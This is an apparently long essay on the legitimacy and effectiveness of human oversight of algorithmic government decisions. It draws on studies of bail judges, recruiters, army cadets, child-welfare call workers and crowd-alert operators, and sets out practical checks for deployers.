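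Even so, people who sit in jail because a judge predicted badly also have a claim to justice, and anyone who defends judges' bail decisions on grounds of individual justice has to account for them. But the estimate also involves a choice. A city could use the better predictions to reduce missed court dates, which mainly helps the courts and the public, or to jail fewer people, which mainly helps defendants. Somebody has to choose between these goals, because predictions can't settle which matters more.

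Huq accepts this kind of limit. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or normative element, now and for the foreseeable future. Weighing robberies on the Hill against stops in the Docks is such a decision, so his critique doesn't imply that the software should decide the patrol plan.

### Whether people think a human is fairer

Research suggests that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference researchers call the human-AI fairness gap (Lat, *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*). Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found this gap in two experiments (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, 2022). It shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. People therefore seem to value human judges partly for the chance to speak and to get an answer they can understand.

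The participants were ordinary people considering hypothetical proceedings, so their answers may differ from those of someone whose own liberty or money is at stake. A sense of fairness can also be self-serving. John Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that privileged majorities may prefer humans to do the profiling for crime and terrorism because they can rely on those humans to be biased in their favour. A survey of the Hill might find strong support for human patrol planning for the same reason.

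Groups sometimes get the human decisions they ask for and are worse off as a result. According to Huq, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. People chose where to look instead, and they found far fewer defective pipes per attempt.

Research on human oversight rarely examines what affected communities want or can do. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that it usually centres on the professional who operates the system and neglects the affected person or group. Researchers study whether a judge or caseworker keeps exercising sound judgement, but Ji also asks whether the people subject to that judgement have the opportunity to understand, question and reshape the decision.

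Ji's paper is a philosophical preprint, mostly about choices that shape a person's life, such as a career. It doesn't measure how many studies ignore affected people, but its complaint fits the patrol case well. The commander could be alert, well trained and free to override the software, and so pass every test of good oversight, even if nobody in the Docks knew a plan existed.

### Fifty thousand people and one commander

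If each district has 50,000 residents, the commander can't hear them all, and US law doesn't require her to. Huq notes that people have no right to an individual hearing before a legislature or an agency makes a general rule, however much it affects them, and he cites two Supreme Court cases from Denver. In 1908 the Court held that property owners were entitled to a hearing before the city charged them individually for paving a street. In 1915 it held that owners were not entitled to one when the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 percent. The Court reasoned that when a rule affects so many people, their protection lies in their power over those who make it.

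The patrol plan is more like the second case. It doesn't single anyone out, and a hearing for each resident would be impossible. But residents have little power over the people who made the plan. They can't vote out the commander, and they may never have heard of the company that wrote the software. They lack democratic control, which is the subject of another group of arguments.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part. He argues that a legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

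Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. The software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. This is efficient, and the workers know roughly what the system is for, but they can find items only by following the route the software plots. Danaher fears that public decisions will come to depend on software in the same way. He thinks it isn't enough to tell people that tax software picks out likely evaders, because respecting citizens as moral equals means letting them scrutinise the factors that make the software pick one person rather than another, though not every detail.

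*The Threat of Algocracy* also acknowledges the benefits of algorithmic decisions. Tax authorities are short of staff, and software that finds more evasion helps to pay for public services. Danaher accepts that legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so he has to weigh lost understanding against better outcomes. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) makes the deeper objection that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights, or of obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by these rights and obligations in the same way, so critics would need other grounds for calling their rule illegitimate. This may be right about a state run by algorithms, but a police force that buys software still has all its obligations, and the force itself breaches them if it can't explain its patrols to the people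 it stops.

Danaher also doubts that human review or any other single remedy would solve the problem, though a combination might. Like Matthias, he points out that a reviewer may be unable to second-guess a system that is too complex to follow.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) is more specific about what people need to understand. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. One of his examples is COMPAS, software that informs decisions about detaining defendants before trial. An individual could once influence bail across many US jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS can do it by telling engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness rather than another.

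Lazar argues that those who govern must be authorised to do so and follow proper procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to find out whether those who govern meet these conditions, so the powerful must explain their decisions. They owe this explanation to the whole community as well as to the person who lost a benefit or went to jail. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises what he thinks they should explain: the decision rules, whether the training data are appropriate evidence, how robust the process is, and whether it reaches the right decisions for the right reasons.

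This argument is no weaker when the decision is about a district, and may be stronger, because the duty is to a community. Huq objects that governments constantly act without giving reasons. Police stop people in the street, appeal courts turn down cases and parliaments pass laws with little justification, and a state that had to explain everything could hardly function. He adds that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed the system. But Lazar can accept both points. He isn't asking for a written justification of every stop, and the designers' reasons are what the community would need to see. If the force told its supplier to minimise robberies and give no weight to fruitless stops, the residents of the Docks could dispute that instruction once they knew about it.

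Amodei's worry about too few "fingers on the button" also applies to civilian government. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that officials who object and judges who block orders protect a democracy against hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Huq concedes that machines make state power easier to use, and that a human role might slow the spread of lethal drones. But officials can obstruct for any political end, including to keep patrols away from people who have asked for them.

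### Who should choose between the districts

Someone has to decide how to weigh fruitless stops against robberies in the patrol plan. In the Docks, the software's plan prevents one robbery for every 60 additional fruitless stops. A shopkeeper there may be more willing than a teenager to accept that trade-off, so even a commander who wanted to side with the Docks would have to choose between its residents.

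She would also have to choose a measure of fairness. The plan treats the two districts alike if she compares the share of stops that find nothing, which is nine out of ten in both. But if she compares the number of fruitless stops, residents of the Docks would face 2,520 a year and residents of the Hill 1,080. Huq reports a similar difficulty with bail algorithms, where equalizing one common measure of false positives between groups makes another unequal. He calls this a problem of equity rather than accuracy, and it remains when humans make the decisions.

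An elected council could settle such things better than the commander. It could hear residents of both districts, require the force to show that the software works, and vote on how to weigh robberies against stops. It could then publish the weights and the number of stops in each district. This would largely meet Lazar's requirement, and nobody would have to approve each week's patrols to make the plan legitimate. The commander would still help to check the model by noticing things like the new phone line, but would not decide whose interests count.

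A vote doesn't always protect the people who are outvoted. If more people vote in the Hill than in the Docks, the council may choose a plan that puts most of the stops in the Docks, explain it fully and still win the next election. Residents of the Docks would know who had decided and why, but they would need a court or an anti-discrimination rule to get the decision changed.

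## What operators do with a recommendation

A court can protect the Docks from an unfair plan, but someone still has to notice when the software behind the plan is wrong. The commander was supposed to help with that. Researchers have tested how well people in similar positions notice such errors, in studies of recruiters, judges, army cadets and child welfare staff.

An operator can fail by accepting a wrong output, for instance by clearing a half-empty square because of a false alert. She can also override a correct output and leave a dangerous crowd in place. A less obvious failure is uneven overriding, when operators correct the system more readily for one group than for another. The combined-error formula counts both wrong acceptances and wrong overrides, but it pools all groups, so it doesn't reveal uneven overriding.

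### Army cadets and aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their first answer.

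The easier pictures showed enough to work out the right answer. When the AI gave wrong advice about these, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. As a share of all the rounds the researchers counted, including those with right advice, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 percent.

Cadets and the public were about equally likely to reject right advice, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper describes counting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals are about as large as they would be if the other rounds were included. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer hasn't rejected anything. By the same reasoning, the true rates of giving in to wrong advice may be higher than 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The gap between the groups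 would probably remain, because the cadets did better in practice rounds and so had more right answers to abandon.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the gap, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit and took part in 2025, while the public had done the task in 2022. The cadets also knew more about AI, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this and for practice scores.

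The cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. A test record may therefore help operators only if they have learned how to use one.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

An operator ought to reject an output that counts someone's sex or nationality against them, even if it predicts well. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals reject such outputs. The researchers, most of them from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

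Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. One group decided alone. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

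The warning did not change how often participants followed the advice. Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Participants with AI advice earned no more than those without it, though most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI's advice.

Ignoring advice this often did not protect people from its bias. The professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. A weak influence on each choice can still change the overall result because it pushes in the same direction every time. The percentage of advice that operators follow is therefore a poor guide to how much the advice affects the group.

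Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that human oversight may not prevent discrimination. Their experiment supports this, but it does not show that the professionals were careless. The generic AI appeared more accurate than the fair one, at about 91 percent compared with 85, although the researchers had no separate data to test either on. Participants who wanted to maximize their earnings therefore had a reason to follow the generic AI. In later interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they represented their employer's perspective, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

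### Following advice that confirms a prejudice

Some researchers suspect that people follow AI mainly when it agrees with them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used the term "selective adherence" in a 2023 paper on public-sector decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues place that paper among research showing that people rely on AI more when it supports their existing beliefs. A caseworker who already suspects one nationality of fraud would then accept a high score for a claimant of that nationality and question the same score for anyone else.

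Agreement between an operator and an AI is, by itself, weak evidence of selective adherence. A recruiter who prefers men will often choose the same man as an AI that prefers men, even if she never reads its advice. To show selective adherence, researchers have to find that operators give the same advice more weight when it fits their prejudice.

Gaudeul and colleagues write that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one, so even a fair AI left them free to choose the kind of applicant they liked.

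A later experiment at the University of Washington used AI suggestions with different amounts of racial bias. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, of whom four were equally qualified and one was unqualified. They chose once without AI, and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased suggestions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices reflected the bias in the suggestions. The researchers made up the suggestions to control their bias, so the experiment can't show how often recruiters see such suggestions at work.

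### Spotting bad advice and correcting it

Operators may not learn to reject bad advice with experience. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment that the economist Johannes Walter ran with Biermann and Horton in 2022. Participants received advice from an algorithm that was sometimes wrong, and they could not identify and improve on the wrong recommendations. Walter wrote in The Parliament Magazine that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

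The explanation led more people to notice that the algorithm was biased, but on average their decisions were no better. Walter concludes that noticing poor advice and correcting it are separate skills. For example, someone may realise that an algorithm overestimates crowds in the rain without knowing whether to cut the estimate by 10 percent or by half.

In an online task where nothing else changed, people did improve when they received feedback on their earlier decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best under such stable conditions, but many operators get little of it. The recruiters and lenders interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they never found out how well they or the AI had done.

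Without feedback, people may also badly misjudge how reliable a system is. Walter cites research by Fussey and Murray, who found that British police thought a facial recognition system was right three times as often as it was. An officer who overestimates the system this much will accept wrong matches even if she thinks carefully about each one.

### Kentucky judges and the cost of a visible mistake

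Some evidence comes from American courts, where decisions have real consequences. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. In 2011 a defendant could get up to 24 points, including seven for a new charge while another case was pending and two for earlier misdemeanour convictions. The judge saw whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but not the exact score. The judge then decided whether to set money bail, which the defendant must post to leave jail.

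*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that nine in ten cases in the months before June 2011 had a low or moderate risk score, but judges set no money bail in only 32 percent of those cases. The state legislature then passed a law that recommended no money bail for all defendants with low or moderate scores and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Most judges already had the prediction before the law, so the recommendation was the main change. The law recommended no money bail for a defendant with 13 points, but not for one with 14. Albright compared defendants on either side of this line before and after the law, and accounted for judges who ignored the risk levels until the law required them to be considered. Among defendants close to the line,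 the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 percent.

The recommendation affected decisions even when the judge could have learned almost nothing from the score. People arrested for a misdemeanour with no risk factors were obviously low risk, yet the share of decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for them.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges expected for a mistake. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge sets bail for someone who can't pay and would have come to court. After the law, a judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. The records can't show what judges were thinking, but this explanation fits the obvious cases better than the idea that judges learned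 something new. It also complicates the argument from responsibility, because an operator may follow advice so that she won't be the only one to answer for the result.

Megan Stevenson found a slight rise in releases after the same law. This is compatible with Albright's finding, since Albright's data end in 2013 and count decisions about money bail, not people leaving jail. More than half of that rise had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020), which also reported that nobody supervised how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them.

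Risk tools had similarly disappointing results in Virginia. The American Constitution Society (2018) found in a brief on both states that the tools clearly recommended less incarceration for many defendants but had little effect on judges' decisions. Judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied Virginia. According to Walter's summary, they found that if judges had followed the recommendations, incarceration would have been considerably lower with no loss of public safety.

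An operator can have good reason to override a score. A judge passing sentence, for example, may also consider how serious the crime was, which a prediction of reoffending leaves out. Bail decisions are a better test of whether overrides improve accuracy, because the judge's legal task is much closer to prediction. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges' overrides were no more accurate than random ones.

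### When overrides favour one group

In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright found that the recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races much the same. Afterwards, white defendants at those risk levels were 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, although the recommendation was the same for both.

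Black defendants were better off than before, so the harm was that they benefited less than white defendants. Some gap would have appeared even if every judge had followed the recommendations, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Albright calculated that, across all risk levels, this would have made them 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from what judges did with the scores.

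Average accuracy can hide differences in how operators treat each group. Suppose a benefits system wrongly lists 100 honest claimants from the Hill and 100 from the Docks, and investigators clear 80 of the 200 after reading their files. If they clear 40 from each district, 60 honest people in each still face an investigation. If they clear 70 from the Hill and 10 from the Docks, 30 honest people from the Hill and 90 from the Docks face one. An auditor who tests only the software would find that it treats the districts alike, and one who counts only the total final errors would find 120 in both cases.

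Honest people can be cleared at different rates in different offices even if no investigator treats anyone differently. The Hill's office may have enough staff to read files properly and clear 70 percent of the honest people on its list, while an overworked office in the Docks clears 10 percent of the honest people on its list. Each office treats everyone it sees the same way, so someone has to compare the offices to find the disparity.

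Part of the Kentucky gap arose this way. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that Albright, in a 2019 version of the research, found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. But judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. More training for judges who rarely follow the tool might reduce the difference between counties, but it would not stop a judge from treating Black and white defendants differently.

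Laboratory researchers, including Green and Chen in their work on pretrial risk scores, had raised the same concern earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarizing research from that period, write that people who have access to a prediction may do better than they did without it but still worse than the prediction alone, and that they may use it in ways that widen racial gaps. Albright's results from real courts are consistent with the point about racial gaps.

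Decision-makers can also have a defensible reason for treating groups differently. Albright cites studies, including Stevenson and Doleac's, suggesting that decision-makers may respond to scores differently depending on a person's age or socioeconomic status. Youth may raise a defendant's risk score because young people reoffend more often, but a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. Few people would defend showing mercy because a defendant is white. A court that finds more overrides for young defendants should therefore ask judges why.

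### The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence that operators can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has scored most reports from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home or receive another report about the child. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

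The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts behind the score, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. They studied 11,802 reports, from January 2015 to December 2017, in which the worker had a real choice.

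The tool changed which reports workers investigated, although they investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it arrived. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

However, the operators sometimes overrode the scores. They investigated 66 percent of the cases that carried the mandatory label on screen, and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They dropped the rest even though doing so took extra effort and a second person's approval.

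Workers were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The recalculated score can be wrong about a family, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the workers were right. The results of home visits are a better check. Among visited families with scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The call workers had apparently recognised many families who needed help even though their scores were too low.

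De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers heard the call and could look up the records behind the score, so when the tool wrongly counted a family's earlier cases as zero, they could still find the right number in the database. They had also made these decisions without a score before. The researchers wonder whether people who joined after 2016 would do as well.

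Workers were better at adding investigations when a family's score was too low than at preventing unnecessary ones when it was too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases mistakenly labelled mandatory, which is above the overall rate, although many of these families may still have been at fairly high risk. Below the highest scores, workers showed no clear tendency to spare families whose risk the tool had overestimated.

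The fault was also unusually easy to correct. If the model had given too much weight to a parent's use of public services, for example, the records would have matched the score and the workers would have had no warning. The workers corrected individual cases, but even good operators can do that for months without anyone fixing the cause. The researchers suggest that the workers might have detected the fault itself if the screen had shown the facts behind each score.

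Unlike in Kentucky, workers here showed no sign of overriding the tool unevenly across groups. After the tool arrived, the share of reports they investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that should have been labelled mandatory, the share rose for both groups and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. So operators don't always widen the gap between groups, although these comparisons might miss a smaller difference.

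De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past records rather than running an experiment, so they can't say which feature of the job mattered most. But the workers were professionals making decisions about real children, and they didn't know that anyone would later compare their decisions with corrected scores, so the result is harder to dismiss than most laboratory findings for or against human oversight. Green (2022) concludes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably oversee algorithms. The Allegheny County study shows that they sometimes can, at least when they have their own access to the facts.

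### From single cases to crowds and targets

In laboratory tasks, researchers can separate errors from sensible disagreement because they know the right answer. But they also decide how often the advice is wrong, and in the cadets' experiment it was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accept more wrong outputs from a system that is constantly accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. A crowd manager whose density alerts have been right all season may therefore be easier to mislead than a cadet who has just seen several bad recommendations.

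The cadets also always got a chance to reconsider when advice arrived, so Kahn and colleagues could not test what people do when a system gives no advice, which matters just as much for a crowd. The hotline offers some evidence, since workers investigated around 30 percent of the lowest-scoring cases. But each of those cases began with a call from someone worried about a child. If a crush starts in front of a camera that raises no alert, nobody may be looking at that screen.

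Court records cover decisions made under real pressure, and they show how habits change over years. Their weakness is that a decision can make it hard to tell whether it was right, a problem that also arises with crowds and air strikes. Once the police have cleared a square, nobody can find out whether a crush would have followed. After a strike, the attacker may never learn who the dead were. Blame also falls differently, since a judge has reason to fear a visible crime after a release, and a crowd manager to fear ignoring an alert before a disaster. If Albright is right about blame, a crowd manager may order too many evacuations for the same reason that Kentucky judges once set bail too often.

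The US military's Maven Smart System helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that an Army corps using it with only twenty people performed comparably to a targeting cell that had over two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. Twenty people who each receive many more recommendations may behave quite differently from cadets who see ten aircraft in a quiet room.

Operators' behaviour may also explain only a small part of what goes wrong. Israel has used the Lavender system to help find suspected combatants in Gaza, and early reports said that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. In that case, even a complete record of overrides would omit the commanders' decision about confidence levels, which did most to determine how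 many civilians were on the list.

Operators can also make a dangerous mistake by rejecting correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

Uneven overriding would be especially hard to find in decisions about crowds, because a mayor may clear a square only a few times a year, while Albright had thousands of bail decisions to compare. If the mayor overrides an alert at a football celebration and follows a similar one at a migrants' demonstration, the weather or the width of the exits might explain the difference. Researchers could learn more by showing crowd managers from many cities the same density figures and camera angles, and changing only who is in the crowd.

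## What an operator needs for the decision to be theirs

The call workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores because they had heard the caller, could open the family's records and could drop a case if a supervisor agreed. If they had seen only the score, they would have had little basis for questioning it.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. An operator needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit the role, meaning she is trying to protect the people affected and not just clear a queue. To see whether these conditions hold on an ordinary shift, a deployer can check for six things: time, information that doesn't come from the system, competence, authority to refuse, freedom from penalty for refusing, and a way to stop the system.

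### A hundred and fifteen seconds per alert

Suppose a transport authority's cameras produce 1,000 alerts a day, and four operators share them on eight-hour shifts. Together they work 32 hours, which gives them about 115 seconds per alert. If each operator spends an hour and a half on breaks, handovers and phone calls, about 94 seconds remain.

That is more than enough time to glance at a suspicious bag. But to judge whether a crowd is dangerous, an operator may have to find a second camera, ring a steward and wait for an answer, which could take five minutes. Even if she takes no breaks, she has time for this only if she dismisses other alerts quickly. If 700 of the 1,000 alerts are obviously harmless and take 20 seconds each, she can spend about 337 seconds on each of the remaining 300.

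When alerts double to 2,000, the average time per alert falls to about 58 seconds. The time available for each serious alert falls by more than half, because the operators now spend twice as long in total on harmless ones. After 1,400 quick dismissals, they have about 145 seconds for each of the other 600, so they can no longer do the five-minute check on every one.

The authority could hire four more operators, or raise the threshold and miss some real dangers. It could also have operators review only a sample, but then nobody checks the other alerts, and the EDPS points out that sampling usually finds mistakes after they have taken effect. If the authority does nothing, the operators will probably look less carefully at everything. This can happen most easily because nobody has to approve it. The person who doubled the alerts by adding cameras or lowering a threshold may never have to review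 them.

Operators can have much less time per alert in the busiest hour than the average suggests. If 250 of the original 1,000 alerts arrive in the hour after a football match, when two operators are on duty, each has about 29 seconds per alert. A deployer should therefore time decisions in the busiest hours and compare them with how long skilled operators need for a proper check when nothing else is waiting. It should also log which cameras and records the operator opened, because an alert can stay on the screen for ten minutes while the operator is away.

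Sometimes an operator learns of a problem when there is no time left to act. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues recount in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before it. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian, but the warning came too late for any driver to use.

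### Something to check the output against

An operator who has only a crowd density figure can either accept it or guess. A camera picture helps, but less if it comes from the camera that produced the figure. A steward's report from the square would provide independent confirmation. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* makes a similar point about intensive care, where agreement between a clinician and a language model isn't independent confirmation if both reason from the same data.

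To measure how well an operator can catch errors, a deployer can list the errors it knows about and ask, for each one, what information would reveal it and whether the operator can get that information in time. Drills can then show whether operators with access to that information catch more errors than operators without it.

The fire at Notre-Dame in 2019 shows how several conditions can fail together, although the alarm system used no AI. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day and had no supervisor with him. He sent a guard to check, but the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade, and the manager didn't answer. The alarm was correct, but the human check delayed the response, and more than 30 minutes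 passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

A wrong suggestion from an AI can mislead even a competent operator. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Experience helped a lot, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a hospital, because the researchers first showed everyone ten correct suggestions to establish trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

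General training in AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with such training diagnosed cases using a language model's advice. Those who got error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who got some flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The EDPS recommends showing operators actual failures of the system they will use. A deployer should also test each operator twice, once without the system and once with wrong outputs mixed in, because someone who does the task well alone can still be easy to mislead.

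### Permission to refuse, and what happens afterwards

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. The rules let advisers override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who read only the rules would have concluded that advisers were free to override the algorithm.

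Override rates can reveal such an office, but they are hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the software, or it may usually have been right. If software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and officers override it 50 times, they may have caught every error. But they would catch only two or three if they chose the 50 at random, so an auditor has to find out which cases they overrode.

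Even operators who are allowed to refuse won't do so if refusing hurts them enough. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported, and often sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, so a careful reviewer would have fallen behind. Many staff processed notices without a proper review.

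The penalty for disagreeing with AI can also come from outside the organisation. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research which found that these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. An operator who expects a similar risk has a reason to accept advice she doubts.

A deployer can compare what happened to operators after wrong refusals with what happened after wrong approvals, including reprimands, lost shifts and poor appraisals. It can also count the clicks and written explanations that each choice requires. An operator should be judged the same way for refusing as for approving, by whether the decision was reasonable given what she knew. If she refuses alerts because she is bored, she should still face consequences.

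An operator also needs to be able to stop the system, not just refuse individual outputs. If a faulty update sends an operator forty false alerts, rejecting each one doesn't prevent more from arriving or fix the same fault at other stations. A stop can also fail technically. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS sometimes pushed the plane's nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS writes that pilots hesitated or struggled to override it, partly because of inadequate training, and two planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

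Unannounced drills can measure how long the system continues to have an effect after someone decides to stop it. The drills should continue once the software is off, because people still have to manage the crowd. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: the human takes over when the system fails, catches its errors, or achieves more with it than either could alone. A deployer that has drilled only taking over has no grounds for claiming the other two.

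### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system used in Gaza. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the magazines, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

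If those figures are right, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, and the list would have included about 3,700 people marked by mistake. More time alone would not have helped much, because checking that the target is a man catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on that check and still approve nearly all the mistakes. To catch the rest, reviewers would have needed to examine the intelligence behind each name.

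The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful.

Both sides could be partly right, because the military described what analysts were required to do and the officers described what analysts actually did. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of such short reviews, but they are outside researchers. No independent investigator is publicly known to have examined the system's logs, so it remains disputed how long reviews took and how much they depended on Lavender.

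An investigator with the logs would want to know how long each review lasted, which sources the reviewer opened, how many targets reviewers rejected and how many of the rejected names were mistakes. The investigator would also need any orders setting the confidence level commanders would accept.

### From a stop button to a conversation

An operator with time, knowledge and authority may still be able to change very little, because of how the software uses her answer. Chiodo and colleagues describe this mathematically by treating the human as an "oracle", the term in the theory of computation for an outside source that a program can consult. Let x be the situation, m(x) what the machine computes from it, and h the operator's way of answering.

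In "trivial monitoring", the result is the machine's answer, m(x), unless the operator stops the process, in which case there is no result. The machine defines a complete function by itself, and the operator can't replace its answer with a different one.

With an endpoint action, the machine processes the input x and the operator acts on its output, so the result is h(m(x)). Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction, in which the program may make one query and the answer is the final result.

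In an involved interaction, the machine alternates between computing and querying the operator, using each answer in the next computation, with no fixed number of rounds. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows any number of queries. Chiodo and colleagues favour it because, with the same operator, it lets the machine and operator solve more problems together and gives her more chances to notice mistakes.

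They illustrate the three with a route planner. It can offer one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It can also prompt the user for who is travelling and when, and may then suggest the train instead.

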